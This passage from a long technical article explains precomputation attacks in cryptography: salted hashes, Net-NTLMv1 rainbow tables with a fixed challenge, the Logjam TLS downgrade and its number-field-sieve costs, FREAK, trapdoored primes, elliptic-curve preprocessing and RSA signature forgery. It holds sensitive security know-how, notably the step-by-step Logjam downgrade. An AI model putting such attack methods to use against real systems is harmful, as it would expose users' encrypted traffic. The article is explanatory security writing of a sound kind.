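Coretti, Dodis and colleagues (2019), in *Random Oracles and Non-Uniformity*, had already proved that salting defeats precomputation in general, but the corresponding term in their bound was ST/K. With an 80-bit salt, and S and T both equal to 2^40, ST/K is 1, so the older bound rules out nothing, whereas the newer term, 2S/K, is 2^(−39). The newer bound is essentially the best possible for collisions, because an attacker can store ready-made collisions for about S of the salts and hope that one of those salts comes up. For inverting a hash, the general bound overestimates the attacker's chances, since a stored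 answer for one hash doesn't help with a different hash that uses the same salt. A separate theorem by Dong and colleagues gives T/N + ST/(KN) for that case, without the factor of log N.

All these results give the attacker unlimited time for the offline phase. In 2023, Ghoshal and Tessaro, in *The Query-Complexity of Preprocessing Attacks*, counted the offline work as well and put no limit on storage. If the attacker computes the hash T₁ times before seeing the salt and T₂ times afterwards, the probability of inverting a salted hash is at most about

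T₁/(KN) + T₂/N.

During the offline phase the attacker doesn't know which of the K possible salts will matter, so on average only one in K of the early computations uses the right salt. To avoid a search of N steps after the theft, the attacker has to do about KN steps before it, which amounts to breaking the hash for every possible salt.

This argument requires the salt to enter every step of the computation. Many hash functions split a long input into blocks and feed the result of each block into the next. The salt goes in only at the beginning, so everyone uses the same function from the second block on. Ghoshal and Tessaro describe how an attacker could exploit this to find collisions. Before learning the salt, the attacker stores collisions that start from many different intermediate results. Once the salt is known, the attacker only has to find a first block that leads from it to one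 of these results. For a hash with N possible outputs, this beats an ordinary search only with more than √N stored collisions, and finding that many takes more than N computations. The attack therefore requires a lot of preparation, but it shows that a salt protects only the part of the computation that depends on it.

### Salts that an attacker can predict

The proofs also assume that the attacker doesn't know the salt in advance. Suppose a system used each user's account number as the salt. No two users would share one, and a batch attack would fail. But if the administrator is always user number 1, an attacker can build a table for salt 1 before stealing anything. Farshim and Tessaro worked out bounds for recovering the passwords of all m users with different kinds of salt. Leaving out constants, and assuming that S is a good deal larger than m, the least number of hash computations their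 bounds allow after the theft is:

| Salts | Without advice | With S bits of advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | N | mN/S |
| Different for each user, but known in advance | mN | m²N/S |
| Random and long enough | mN | mN |

In the second row, the attacker can reserve S/m bits of advice for each user. Each of the m searches then takes about mN/S steps. With known salts, the attacker therefore has to split the advice only among the actual users, whereas long random salts have so many possible values that splitting the advice among them makes it useless.

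Values that look random can still be easy to predict. Morris and Thompson describe a computer centre that assigned its users random passwords of eight letters and digits. They estimated that trying all such strings would take 112 years. But the program that generated the passwords had so few possible starting values that an attacker produced and tested every password it could make in about a minute. The Unix salt had a milder fault of the same kind. A message on MIT's Athena Bugs mailing list reported that the password program read the clock but discarded the result, so the salt depended only on the process ID, a number that the operating system gives to each running program.

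### A challenge that the attacker can fix

Net-NTLMv1 is the old Windows login protocol for which Mandiant published rainbow tables in January 2026. When a user logs in, the server sends an 8-byte number called the challenge, which at first looks like a much better salt than a 12-bit one. The user's computer, the client, derives three DES keys from a hash of the password, encrypts the challenge with each key, and sends back the three results. *Into The Rainbow* (Knecht, 2026) explains that anyone who recovers the three keys can reassemble the password hash. One key has only two unknown bytes and takes almost no work to recover, so most of the work is in recovering the other two, each a 56-bit DES key.

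The challenge has 2^64 possible values, and a table covers only one of them. An eavesdropper who records a login between two honest computers will almost certainly see a challenge that nobody has a table for. But the server picks the challenge, so an attacker who impersonates the server can send the same one every time, which makes K equal to 1. Every client that answers then computes the same function, the encryption of that fixed value, and a single set of tables works against all of them.

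The Mandiant tables are for one such fixed challenge. According to Knecht, there are 4,096 of them, at about 2.1 gigabytes each, or 8.8 terabytes in all. (Unix also has 4,096 salts, but this is a coincidence.) Each table has about 134 million chains of 881,689 links. Counting repeats, the chains contain about 6.7 times as many keys as DES has, because chains overlap and merge.

Knecht puts the coverage at about 99.9% of all keys. That matches 4,096 tables that overlap only by chance, since 1 − e^(−6.7) is 99.9%. But in Knecht's description of a search, the attacker calculates one set of possible endpoints and looks them up in all the tables, which suggests that the tables share a single series of reduction functions. In that case, chains from different tables can merge, and Oechslin's formula gives a coverage of about 95% per key, or 90% for both keys together.

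Losby (2026), announcing the tables' release in *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1*, says they allow key recovery in under 12 hours on consumer hardware costing less than $600. Knecht needed about an hour per key, including 45 minutes of disk lookups. In the first stage, a graphics card followed the chain from every position where the key might be, completing roughly 3.9 × 10^11 steps in 12 minutes. At that speed, the same card would need up to four years to find one key by exhaustive search and almost thirty years to compute the tables.

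P is zero for everyone else because Mandiant has already done that computation. Losby writes that people who wanted to recover keys previously often had to send sensitive data to an outside service or buy expensive hardware. Mandiant said it wanted to let security staff demonstrate the danger to organizations that still use the protocol. Experts have known about the protocol's weaknesses since at least 1999, and Losby advises these organizations to disable it immediately.

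The size of the computation also shows that a salt can be too short to prevent precomputation. The computation took about 150 times as many DES encryptions as Oechslin would have needed to build his LanManager tables for all 4,096 values of a 12-bit salt. A longer salt would solve that problem. But variation protects against precomputation only if the attacker can neither choose nor predict it, so a longer challenge would not help Net-NTLMv1, where an attacker can fix the challenge whatever its length.

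Letting both sides contribute to the value solves this problem. The tables work only on logins without Extended Session Security, an option in which the client mixes its own random number into the challenge. Leach's 1999 mailing-list post *MS Chap v2 analysis* explains the same principle for MS-CHAPv2, a related Microsoft protocol. When the server proves its identity to the client, its reply depends on random values from both sides. Otherwise, an attacker posing as the client could control what the server encrypted and look up the reply in a precomputed table.

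## Logjam: one computation for every key exchange on the same prime

TLS encrypts connections between browsers and websites, and each side contributes a fresh random value to every connection. In 2015 Adrian and colleagues still broke TLS connections with work they had done in advance. Fresh random values made prepared tables useless against the login protocols above, but in TLS they play no part in the calculation the attacker has to reverse, y = g^x mod p. Many servers also used the same p, so the attacker could reuse the advance work against all of them.

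In this section, a target is one key exchange. The attacker sees the number y that the server sends and wants to find the secret exponent x that the server used to compute y.

### Logarithms of small primes

The number field sieve is the best method known for finding x when p is large. It belongs to a family of methods called index calculus, and you can follow the basic idea by hand with small numbers.

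With p = 107 and g = 2, log 3 means the exponent for which 2^(log 3) mod 107 = 3. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so log 15 is log 3 + log 5. Adding a multiple of 106 to an exponent doesn't change the result, because 2^106 mod 107 = 1.

The attacker first looks for pairs of numbers that differ by 107 and have only small prime factors. Two numbers that differ by 107 are equal modulo 107, so each pair gives an equation between logarithms:

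- 108 and 1 give 2² × 3³ = 1, so 2 log 2 + 3 log 3 = 0.
- 112 and 5 give 2⁴ × 7 = 5, so 4 log 2 + log 7 = log 5.
- 128 and 21 give 2⁷ = 3 × 7, so 7 log 2 = log 3 + log 7.

Since g is 2, log 2 is 1. Solving the equations modulo 106 then gives log 3 = 70, log 7 = 43 and log 5 = 47.

The attacker needs a target only at this point. Suppose a server sends y = 19. Doubling it three times gives 38, 76 and 152 − 107 = 45, which is 3² × 5. Each doubling adds 1 to the logarithm, so x + 3 = 70 + 70 + 47 = 187. That makes x = 184, or 78 after subtracting 106, and 2^78 mod 107 is 19. If another server sends 61, one doubling gives 122 − 107 = 15, which is 3 × 5, so x = 70 + 47 − 1 = 116, which reduces to 10 in the same way.

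The same four logarithms work for any y, though some values take more doublings than others. A table of logarithms can be tiny compared with the number of possible targets and still work for all of them, whereas a rainbow table recovers only passwords that its chains passed through.

### The four stages

With a prime of 512 bits, pairs like 108 and 1 are extremely hard to find, since large numbers rarely have only small factors. The number field sieve gets round this by working with smaller numbers. Adrian and colleagues divide it into four stages:

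1. Polynomial selection. The attacker picks a polynomial f, typically of degree 5 or 6, that has a root modulo p. Adding a root of f to the ordinary fractions gives a number field, a second number system with its own version of prime factors. An ordinary integer and an element of the number field can then stand for the same value modulo p, as 108 and 1 did, while both are small enough to have a reasonable chance of splitting into small factors.
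2. Sieving. The attacker searches through huge numbers of such pairs and keeps those in which every prime factor on both sides is below some bound B. Each one is called a relation.
3. Linear algebra. Each relation is an equation between unknown logarithms. The attacker puts them into a matrix, which consists almost entirely of zeros, and solves it. The result is a database of logarithms of small elements.
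4. Descent. The attacker takes y and looks for a way to write it in terms of medium-sized primes. More sieving replaces each of those with smaller primes, until all of them are in the database. Adding up their logarithms gives x.

The first three stages depend only on p, so they form the offline phase. Descent is the only stage that uses y. (It is also the only one that uses g. The small example brought in g earlier, to fix log 2 at 1.)

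To describe how long these stages take, cryptographers use the notation

L(1/3, k) = exp((k + o(1)) (ln p)^(1/3) (ln ln p)^(2/3)),

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as p grows. The 1/3 places the method between two extremes. If the exponents were 1 and 0 instead of 1/3 and 2/3, the time would be a power of p itself, which is hopeless for a large prime. If they were 0 and 1, it would be a power of the number of digits in p, which is easy. The constant k then separates methods of the same type. The precomputation takes L(1/3, 1.923) and descent takes L(1/3, 1.232).

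For a 512-bit prime, (ln p)^(1/3) (ln ln p)^(2/3) is about 23. Without the o(1) term, the formula gives 1.8 × 10^19 for the precomputation and 2.1 × 10^12 for descent, a ratio of about eight million. The ratio in the experiment described below was half a million at most. Adrian and colleagues warn that the o(1) can hide large factors, so the formula is better for estimating how the work grows than for estimating the amount of work at a given size. Because k is smaller for descent, the ratio of precomputation to descent increases as primes get longer.

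Early papers on the method reported that descent would take as long as the precomputation, so an attacker who kept the database would have saved only about half the work on each further target. Joux and Lercier (2003), in *Improvements to the general number field sieve for discrete logarithms*, found a way to compute individual logarithms without solving a very large linear system for each one. Later work brought k for descent down to 1.442. Barbulescu lowered it to 1.232 in *Improvements on the Discrete Logarithm Problem in GF(p)* by adapting Carl Pomerance's idea of early abort, in which the attacker gives up on a candidate if the first attempts to factor it go badly. Adrian and colleagues suspect that the early reports help explain why so few people who built systems knew the danger of sharing a prime, although mathematical cryptographers knew it well.

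### A week's work on one prime

Adrian and colleagues adapted a free program, CADO-NFS, and ran the first three stages on three 512-bit primes that web servers were using. Each prime took about the same time. A core-hour is one hour of work by one processor core.

| Stage | Running time | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial selection | 3 hours | 7,600 core-hours |
| Sieving | 15 hours | 21,400 core-hours |
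| Linear algebra | 120 hours | 60,000 core-hours |
| Descent, for each target | 70 seconds (median) | 10 core-minutes |

The first two stages ran in idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 cores. Sieving produced 40 million relations, 28 million of them distinct. The relations involved 15.2 million primes of at most 27 bits, counting both ordinary primes and their counterparts in the number field. The matrix had about 2.2 million rows and columns, with an average of 113 nonzero entries per row. A cluster of 36 machines solved it in five days. Each precomputation took slightly over a week in total.

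The Logjam team deliberately sieved more than they had to, because extra relations make the matrix smaller, and sieving is easy to split among thousands of cores while linear algebra is not. The extra relations also produced a larger database, which made descent faster. An attacker can therefore move work from the online phase to the offline phase, much as a larger rainbow table makes each search shorter.

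The database for each prime took about 2.5 gigabytes, less than twice the size of Oechslin's tables for Windows passwords. Adrian and colleagues kept it in the memory of a 36-core server and computed 3,500 logarithms. Each took between 34 and 206 seconds, with a median of 70.

The precomputation has become faster since then. In a 2019 revision of the paper, Adrian and colleagues report that a 2017 release of CADO-NFS sieves 20% faster and solves the same matrix in 9,000 core-hours instead of 60,000. With newer hardware as well, the precomputation takes about two days instead of a week.

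### How browsers came to accept a 512-bit prime

In 2015, most websites that supported Diffie-Hellman used 1,024-bit primes, far too large for Adrian and colleagues to attack. But in the 1990s the United States had restricted exports of strong encryption, so early versions of TLS included a weakened form of Diffie-Hellman with primes of at most 512 bits. Many servers still supported this export version after the restrictions ended. People considered that safe because modern browsers never requested it.

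A normal TLS connection that uses Diffie-Hellman begins like this:

1. The browser sends a random value and a list of the cipher suites it supports. A cipher suite is a combination of algorithms for the connection.
2. The server replies with its own random value and the cipher suite it has chosen.
3. The server sends p, g and y = g^x mod p. It signs these three numbers, together with the two random values, using the long-term key from its certificate.
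4. The browser checks the signature and sends back its own number, g^a mod p.
5. Both sides compute the shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. Each then sends a "Finished" message, which contains a checksum of all the messages it has seen. Only someone who knows the shared secret can calculate this checksum.

An attacker who controls the network between the browser and the server can change their messages. In step 1, the attacker replaces the browser's list with one that contains only the export version of Diffie-Hellman. The server responds as it would to a very old browser and chooses the export version. The attacker changes this reply to indicate ordinary Diffie-Hellman, so the browser continues as if the server had chosen that. The attacker then forwards the signed message in step 3, which contains a 512-bit prime, without changing it.

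The signature is genuine, so the browser accepts it. It proves that the server sent this prime, and because it covers the random values, the attacker can't reuse a signed message from an earlier connection. But it doesn't cover the cipher suite, and export messages have the same format as ordinary ones, so nothing in step 3 shows which version of the protocol the server is using. Matthew Green, one of the researchers behind Logjam, explains in his blog post *Attack of week logjam* (2015) that the exchange looks to the browser just like standard Diffie-Hellman with very poor parameters.

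The browser could have rejected the prime for being too short, but Internet Explorer, Chrome, Firefox and Opera all accepted 512-bit primes, and Safari accepted primes as short as 16 bits. They had some reason to, since a stricter browser could not have used Diffie-Hellman with some servers. Adrian and colleagues found 2,631 servers with trusted certificates that used primes of 512 bits or fewer even in ordinary Diffie-Hellman.

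The Finished messages should expose the attack, because the browser and the server have seen different versions of the conversation. But an attacker who uses the precomputation to find x can calculate the shared secret, derive the same keys as the browser, and forge a Finished message that matches what the browser saw. The random values go into those keys too, but they travel unencrypted, so the attacker knows them. The attacker can then impersonate the server and read whatever the browser sends.

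### Seventy seconds during a connection

The attacker has to find x before the browser gives up waiting. Without precomputation this would take a week, so the attack would be impossible rather than merely expensive. Even 70 seconds is a long time for a web page to load, and most of the browsers that Adrian and colleagues tested closed the connection after a minute. They describe several ways to deal with the delay:

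- Programs such as curl and git, which often download files with nobody watching, wait for a long time or indefinitely.
- Firefox restarted its timer whenever it received a TLS warning message, so an attacker could keep the connection open by sending warnings. The user might not notice if the connection was for some item in the background of a page.
- Some browsers used a feature called False Start, which sends the first request before the server's Finished message arrives. The attacker can record this request and decrypt it later. It often contains a password or a cookie, a piece of data that identifies a logged-in user.
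- Some servers used the same x for many connections, so the attacker could compute it once and then attack later connections without delay. In a sample of servers that supported ordinary Diffie-Hellman, 17% repeated a value at least once in 20 connections. But among servers that supported the export version, only 0.1% did.

Servers that used a short prime in ordinary Diffie-Hellman were even easier to attack, because an eavesdropper could record a connection without altering it and decrypt it later. Adrian and colleagues did this with test connections to www.fbi.gov, which until April 2015 used a 512-bit prime supplied with OpenSSL. It was the third prime for which they had done the precomputation.

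### One prime on half a million servers

Adrian and colleagues scanned the whole public internet and the million most popular domains in March 2015 to see how many servers shared a prime. Of the 539,000 popular domains that supported encrypted connections, 8.4% (about 45,000) still accepted export Diffie-Hellman, as did 4.9% of the 14.3 million servers with trusted certificates.

Any server could have generated its own prime, but almost none did. According to Green's post, "generating prime numbers is scary", so programmers use a value built into the software or supplied with the operating system. The most common 512-bit prime had been included with Apache, a widely used web server program, since 2005. The next most common was the default in mod_ssl, an Apache module, and dated from 1999. The last two columns of the table below follow from the scan results and the 89,000 core-hours each precomputation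 took.

| Prime | Share of vulnerable popular sites | Number of sites | Precomputation per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 82% | about 37,000 | 2.4 core-hours |
| mod_ssl | 10% | about 4,500 | 20 core-hours |
| 463 others | 8% | about 8 for each prime | about 11,000 core-hours |

The two most common primes accounted for 92.3% of the vulnerable popular sites and 92.5% of the vulnerable servers with trusted certificates. About 564,000 of those servers used the Apache prime and 89,000 used the mod_ssl prime.

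The first week of computing therefore exposed about 7% of all the popular sites with encryption, and the second week added less than one percentage point. Covering the other 3,600 or so sites with equally weak primes would have taken 463 more precomputations, or nearly nine years at the same pace. Those sites were somewhat protected because hardly any others used the same primes.

### The cost per connection

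For a single prime, the one-time computation P takes 7,600 + 21,400 + 60,000 = 89,000 core-hours. Adrian and colleagues put each descent, c, at 10 core-minutes. If the attacker breaks n connections, the average computation per connection is P/n + c, which is about 89 core-hours for a thousand connections and about 10.5 core-minutes for ten million.

The share of the one-time cost that falls on each connection, P/n, equals c when

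n = 89,000 × 60 / 10 = 534,000.

Precomputation makes up most of the average work per connection until the attacker has broken this number of connections, after which descent makes up most of it. Breaking one connection to each of the 564,000 servers that use the Apache prime would be enough to reach this number.

The figure of 10 core-minutes is rather low, given that a descent took 70 seconds on a 36-core machine, or 42 core-minutes. Many of the cores were probably idle for part of that time, since Adrian and colleagues mention that dividing the work better among cores would speed up descent. An attacker who rents the whole machine pays for the idle cores too. Setting c to 42 core-minutes lowers the point where P/n equals c to about 127,000 connections.

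The number of connections at which P/n equals c falls again with the newer software, which sieves 20% faster and takes 9,000 core-hours for the matrix. That brings P to about 34,000 core-hours. If descent has not changed, the number is about 204,000 connections with the lower value of c and about 49,000 with the higher one.

None of these figures is the number of connections an attacker needs before preparing is worthwhile. That depends on s, the work per target without preparation. Oechslin's rainbow tables began to save work only after about twenty passwords. In the number field sieve, however, the precomputation is simply the first three stages of the best known attack on a single key exchange. An attacker has to do it even for one target, so s is about P + c, and keeping the database saves work from the second connection onwards. (Someone who only ever wanted one logarithm could sieve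 a little less.)

### FREAK

Two months before Logjam, another group of researchers published FREAK, an attack that also forced connections down to 512-bit export encryption. David Adrian describes the course of the two attacks as identical in his slides *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (2016). But FREAK targeted RSA, a different way of agreeing on a key. In RSA, the server publishes a number N, the product of two secret primes, and the browser uses N to encrypt a secret and send it to the server. Anyone who can factor N can decrypt that secret.

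In *A Messy State of the Union*, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) found the flaw by sending TLS programs messages in the wrong order and watching how they reacted. Several programs that had asked for ordinary RSA accepted and used a 512-bit export key, which should never arrive in an ordinary RSA connection. This was a programming error that a software update could fix, whereas in Logjam the browser followed the protocol correctly.

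Factoring a 512-bit number also uses a form of the number field sieve, but it is much easier than the precomputation for a prime of the same length. Adrian and colleagues put factoring at 0.83 core-years, or about 7,300 core-hours, roughly a twelfth of the 89,000 core-hours for the precomputation. This is mainly because the matrix for factoring contains only zeros and ones, while the matrix for logarithms requires arithmetic with very large numbers. According to Green's post on FREAK, *Attack of the week* (2015), the cryptographer Nadia Heninger factored several export keys on rented computers. Each took about 7.5 hours and cost about $104.

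FREAK also affected more servers. The post reports that 36.7% of 14 million sites with trusted certificates supported export RSA. But each server had generated its own N, and factoring one doesn't help with another. Servers can all use the same Diffie-Hellman prime because nothing about it is secret, whereas servers that shared an N could decrypt each other's connections. Attacking thirteen servers with FREAK takes more work than one Logjam precomputation. At $104 per server, attacking as many servers as used the Apache prime would have cost about $59 million.

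FREAK did allow some reuse. Generating an RSA key takes some computation, so Apache by default made one export key at startup and kept it until it restarted, typically days later according to Beurdouche and colleagues. Every connection to the server in that time used the same N. The attacker could take their time factoring it and then decrypt each connection with almost no further work.

Adrian and colleagues write that Logjam takes far less computation per compromised connection than FREAK. This is true for an attacker who wants a few connections to each of many servers, but FREAK may take less on a single busy server. If the attacker can intercept more than about 44,000 connections before the server restarts, FREAK's 7,300 core-hours come to less than 10 core-minutes per connection, which is what Logjam needs for descent alone.

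A server could defend against FREAK by making a new key for every connection, since an attacker could hardly keep a browser waiting for the 7.5 hours needed to factor it. A reader of *Attack of the week* tested 368 servers that offered export RSA and reported in a comment that 137 of them used a different key each time. Nearly all the servers that offered export Diffie-Hellman took the equivalent precaution of picking a new secret exponent for each connection, but this didn't protect them from Logjam because they kept using the same prime.

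## When a shared parameter is dangerous and when it is not

Sharing alone doesn't show whether precomputation is a threat. Logjam attacked a prime that was short as well as widely shared. In 2015 servers shared their longer primes just as widely, and nearly everyone who uses elliptic curves for key exchange uses one of a handful of curves that cryptographers recommend. RSA users don't share keys, yet attackers can do some of the work against RSA in advance.

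### The 1,024-bit primes

Adrian and colleagues estimated the work for a 1,024-bit prime by scaling up from 768 bits, where they could extrapolate from earlier records and their own experiments. The formula for the number field sieve implies that the precomputation takes 1,220 times as long at 1,024 bits. They relied more on testing for descent, whose first stage took 22 core-days for a 1,024-bit target, and estimated about 30 core-days for the whole descent.

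| Length of prime | Precomputation (P) | Each logarithm afterwards (c) | P/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits, measured | 10 core-years | 10 core-minutes | 534,000 |
| 768 bits, estimated | 36,500 core-years | 2 core-days | 6.7 million |
| 1,024 bits, estimated | 45 million core-years | 30 core-days | 550 million |

Linear algebra would have taken most of the 45 million core-years. Titan, then the most powerful supercomputer in the United States, had 300,000 cores and would have needed 117 years for it. Finishing the linear algebra in one year would have taken about $11 billion of such machines. Special-purpose chips might have reduced the cost to hundreds of millions of dollars, if they helped as much as others had predicted for factoring. Chips to finish the sieving in a year would have added only about $8 million.

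Two precomputations, each for a single prime, would have exposed a large part of the internet to an eavesdropper who never altered a message. One of the primes, Oakley Group 2, had been in internet standards since 1998. In the 2015 scans, 66% of servers for virtual private networks (VPNs) preferred it when they used IKEv1, an older protocol for agreeing on keys. This figure excludes the 56% of responding VPN servers that rejected every proposal in the scan. Among servers for SSH, a protocol for remote logins, 26% preferred Oakley Group 2. The precomputation for the other prime would have exposed 18% of the million most popular websites with encryption.

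The precomputation averages 12.5 core-years per server across the 3.6 million SSH servers, only slightly more than the Logjam team spent on a single 512-bit prime.

### The NSA hypothesis

Edward Snowden leaked documents about how the US National Security Agency (NSA) decrypted VPN traffic, and *Der Spiegel* published some of them. A system called TURMOIL recorded the traffic and sent the opening messages of each connection of interest to a computing centre. TURMOIL held the encrypted data for up to 15 minutes while it waited for the keys. The NSA aimed for 100,000 keys an hour, but the documents don't describe how the centre found them.

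Adrian and colleagues suggest that the NSA computed discrete logarithms. An attacker who does this against IKEv1 needs the opening messages from both sides and, if the two ends agreed on a secret beforehand, that pre-shared key. The NSA's system also required both sides' messages, which sometimes travelled by different routes and were hard to match up, and its analysts searched for pre-shared keys in router configurations and system administrators' messages. The agency could probably have afforded the computation, since the US cryptologic programme that includes it had a budget of $10.5 billion in 2012.

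Another possible explanation is the software planted on VPN devices, which the documents also mention. Adrian and colleagues think this was a separate method, because it worked without the opening messages. But the target of 100,000 keys an hour is hard to reconcile with their estimate for descent. At 30 core-days each, that many logarithms would need 72 million cores running continuously, as many as 240 Titans have. The NSA could have used its sieving chips for descent too, and one opening exchange can provide several keys, so the real burden might have been much smaller. The documents would fit any method that recovers the shared secret from recorded messages, and Adrian and colleagues accept that their explanation isn't conclusive.

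### How the estimates have aged

The 2015 estimate for factoring has held up well, but the one for discrete logarithms now looks too high. In 2016 Kleinjung, Diem and colleagues announced a 768-bit discrete logarithm that took roughly a sixth of the predicted work. In 2019 Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues used the same software and hardware to factor a 795-bit number and compute a discrete logarithm modulo a 795-bit prime. Factoring took about 900 core-years and the logarithm about 3,100, a ratio of 3.4. The 2015 estimates for 1,024 bits were 1.12 million core-years for factoring and 45 million for the logarithm precomputation, a ratio of 40.

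Two factorizations in September 2026 help update the figure for factoring. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that a team at Cognition factored RSA-260, a challenge number of 260 decimal digits (862 bits), using about 13.5 years of computing on a single graphics processor (GPU). That would cost roughly $400,000 at market prices. RSA-896, an 896-bit number, was factored sixteen days later. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Stephen Weis factored it in ten days with about 30 GPU-years of computing.

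AI systems did much of the programming in both cases, but the algorithm was still the number field sieve. The formula predicts that RSA-896 takes 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and the GPU-years differ by a factor of 2.2. For a 1,024-bit number, it predicts nearly 80 times as much work as RSA-260, or about $31 million. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation* estimates $30 million. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a recent estimate of 500,000 to a million core-years by cryptographers working with Google DeepMind, slightly less than the 2015 figure.

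If the ratio of 3.4 also held at 1,024 bits, the precomputation for a shared prime would take between 1.7 and 3.4 million core-years and cost around $100 million. This is a rough guess, since linear algebra may become a larger part of the work as primes get longer, but it suggests that the 1,024-bit primes were at least as dangerous as people thought in 2015.

### Larger primes or fresh ones

Every server could generate its own 1,024-bit prime, and an attacker would then have to repeat the precomputation for each server. But a government that can afford one precomputation may consider a single important server worth the expense. The attacker also may not have to start from scratch each time. *Discrete Logarithm Factory* (2023) builds on a variant of the number field sieve that speeds up the work when an attacker targets several primes.

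Servers also make mistakes when they generate primes. Adrian and colleagues saw about 70,000 different moduli in their scans, and nine weren't prime. Another 4,800 were not safe primes, meaning that (p − 1)/2 was not prime. This can let an attacker recover the secret exponent piece by piece if g and the exponent are also badly chosen. The team did this for 159 servers.

A deliberately weak prime is harder to detect because it looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the polynomial used to construct it. Normally the attacker receives p and has to look for a polynomial that suits it. Someone who chooses p can start with a polynomial that has unusually small coefficients, then search for a prime that fits it. The numbers in the sieving stage are then smaller and more likely to split into small factors. Anyone who knows the polynomial can use the special number field sieve, a faster version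 that reduces the constant k in the formula from 1.923 to 1.526.

Fried, Gaudry and colleagues tested such a trapdoor in *A Kilobit Hidden SNFS Discrete Logarithm Computation* (2016). They made a 1,024-bit prime with a hidden polynomial and computed discrete logarithms modulo it in a little over two months on an academic cluster. The computation took about 385 core-years, compared with an estimated 45 million for an ordinary prime. They found no trapdoored prime in wide use, but they consider such a trapdoor practically impossible to detect.

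The defence against trapdoored primes is to generate primes by a repeatable procedure that leaves almost no room for choice. The Oakley primes, for example, come from the digits of π. The risk of trapdoors is partly a reason to share primes, because experts can check a shared prime of this kind once for everybody, whereas a browser that receives a new prime from every server has to check each one.

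Adrian and colleagues recommend fresh primes only for systems that can't move beyond 1,024 bits. For other servers that still use this form of Diffie-Hellman, they recommend primes of at least 2,048 bits, which can still be shared. Precomputation for a 2,048-bit prime is about 10^9 times harder than for a 1,024-bit one, or 4.5 × 10^16 core-years based on the 2015 estimate. By the formula, descent would also take about 650,000 times longer, so each logarithm would take about 50,000 core-years even after the precomputation.

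A salt multiplies the number of precomputations an attacker needs, whereas with a longer prime the attacker still needs only one, but it is infeasible.

Adrian and colleagues add that 2,048-bit primes will remain secure unless there is a major algorithmic improvement. In December 2026 the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the call, and that nobody appears to have "cracked" current encryption. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the findings affect shared primes.

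### Elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman replaces multiplication modulo p with a rule for adding points on a curve. The secret x is the number of copies of a fixed point G that a user adds together, and the attacker has to find x from the resulting point. Almost everyone uses one of a few standard curves, such as P-256 or Curve25519, so an attacker could do the precomputation for one curve and use the results against millions of people.

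The best known way to do this resembles Hellman's chains. The attacker starts from a known multiple of G and takes a long walk from point to point. Each step adds a known multiple of G that depends only on the current point. The walk ends at a distinguished point, and the attacker stores that point along with which multiple of G it is.

In the online phase, the attacker starts a similar walk from the target point. If this walk reaches any point on a stored walk, it follows that walk to its endpoint. The attacker knows how many copies of G the endpoint contains and how many the new walk has added, so subtracting the second number from the first gives x. The attack therefore relies on merges, which waste storage in Hellman's tables.

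Suppose there are N points, and the attacker stores M walks of T steps each. These cover about MT points, so each step of the new walk has a chance of about MT/N of hitting one of them. After T steps, the expected number of hits is MT²/N. The attack therefore usually works when

MT² = N,

apart from constant factors. The online phase takes T steps and the offline phase takes MT.

On a 256-bit curve, N is about 2^256. Breaking one key without preparation takes about √N = 2^128 steps. To reduce the time for each key by a factor F, the attacker needs F² stored walks and F × 2^128 steps of preparation. In Logjam, precomputation took about as much work as breaking one key exchange from scratch, and it cut the work for each later one by a factor of about half a million. On a curve, the same reduction would require as much preparation as breaking half a million keys from scratch.

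If the attacker stores as many walks as each walk has steps, M and T are both N^(1/3), or about 2^85. The offline phase then takes N^(2/3) steps, or about 2^171, which is 2^43 times the work of breaking a single key. At 32 bytes each, the endpoints would fill about a million billion terabytes.

In *The Discrete-Logarithm Problem with Preprocessing* (2018), Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan proved that no generic attack, meaning one that only adds and compares points, can do much better. Up to logarithmic factors, MT² must be at least N even if the attacker has unlimited time for the offline phase. Reducing T substantially also requires the number of offline steps multiplied by T to be at least about N. Fewer than 2^128 offline steps would therefore be almost useless against a 256-bit curve.

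The bound applies only to generic attacks. For a 1,024-bit prime, the same calculation would put both M and T at about 2^341, yet the number field sieve needs only 30 core-days after its precomputation. The sieve gets around the bound by treating group elements as numbers and factoring them into primes. Nobody has published a comparable shortcut for points on well-chosen curves. If someone found one, and most of its work depended only on the curve, the standard curves would be in the same position as the Apache prime.

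### Forged RSA signatures

The owner of an RSA key signs a message, represented as a number m, by raising m to a secret power modulo the public number N. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to a public power modulo N and seeing whether the result is m. If the system signs m directly, multiplying two signatures gives a valid signature on the product of the two messages.

For example, suppose N = 55 and the public power is 3. The signature on 2 is 18, because 18³ mod 55 = 2, and the signature on 3 is 42. Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, an attacker who has these two signatures can compute 18 × 18 × 42 mod 55 = 23 without knowing that 55 = 5 × 11. This is a valid signature on 12, because 23³ mod 55 = 12.

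*Nearly SNFS-Speed Signature Forgery Sans Factoring N* (September 2026) combines this principle with the number field sieve. In an experiment on a 1,024-bit key, the attackers obtained about 2^32 signatures from the device that held the key and used 1,200 core-years of computing. This preparation let them forge signatures on messages chosen later, with each forgery taking about 180 core-years. Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, describes the attack as within reach of governments but not yet very practical.

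The targets in this attack are messages that share one victim's key. Attacking another victim's key would require another 1,200 core-years and four billion more signatures, which would take about 50 days to collect even at a thousand a second. Preparation also saves much less than in Logjam. The first forgery takes 1,380 core-years and later ones take 180, so the average per forgery can never fall by more than a factor of about eight.

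An attacker who wanted thousands of forgeries would do better to factor N, because that reveals the secret exponent, and each signature then takes almost no further computation. If factoring takes 500,000 to a million core-years, it becomes the better choice somewhere between 2,800 and 5,500 forgeries.

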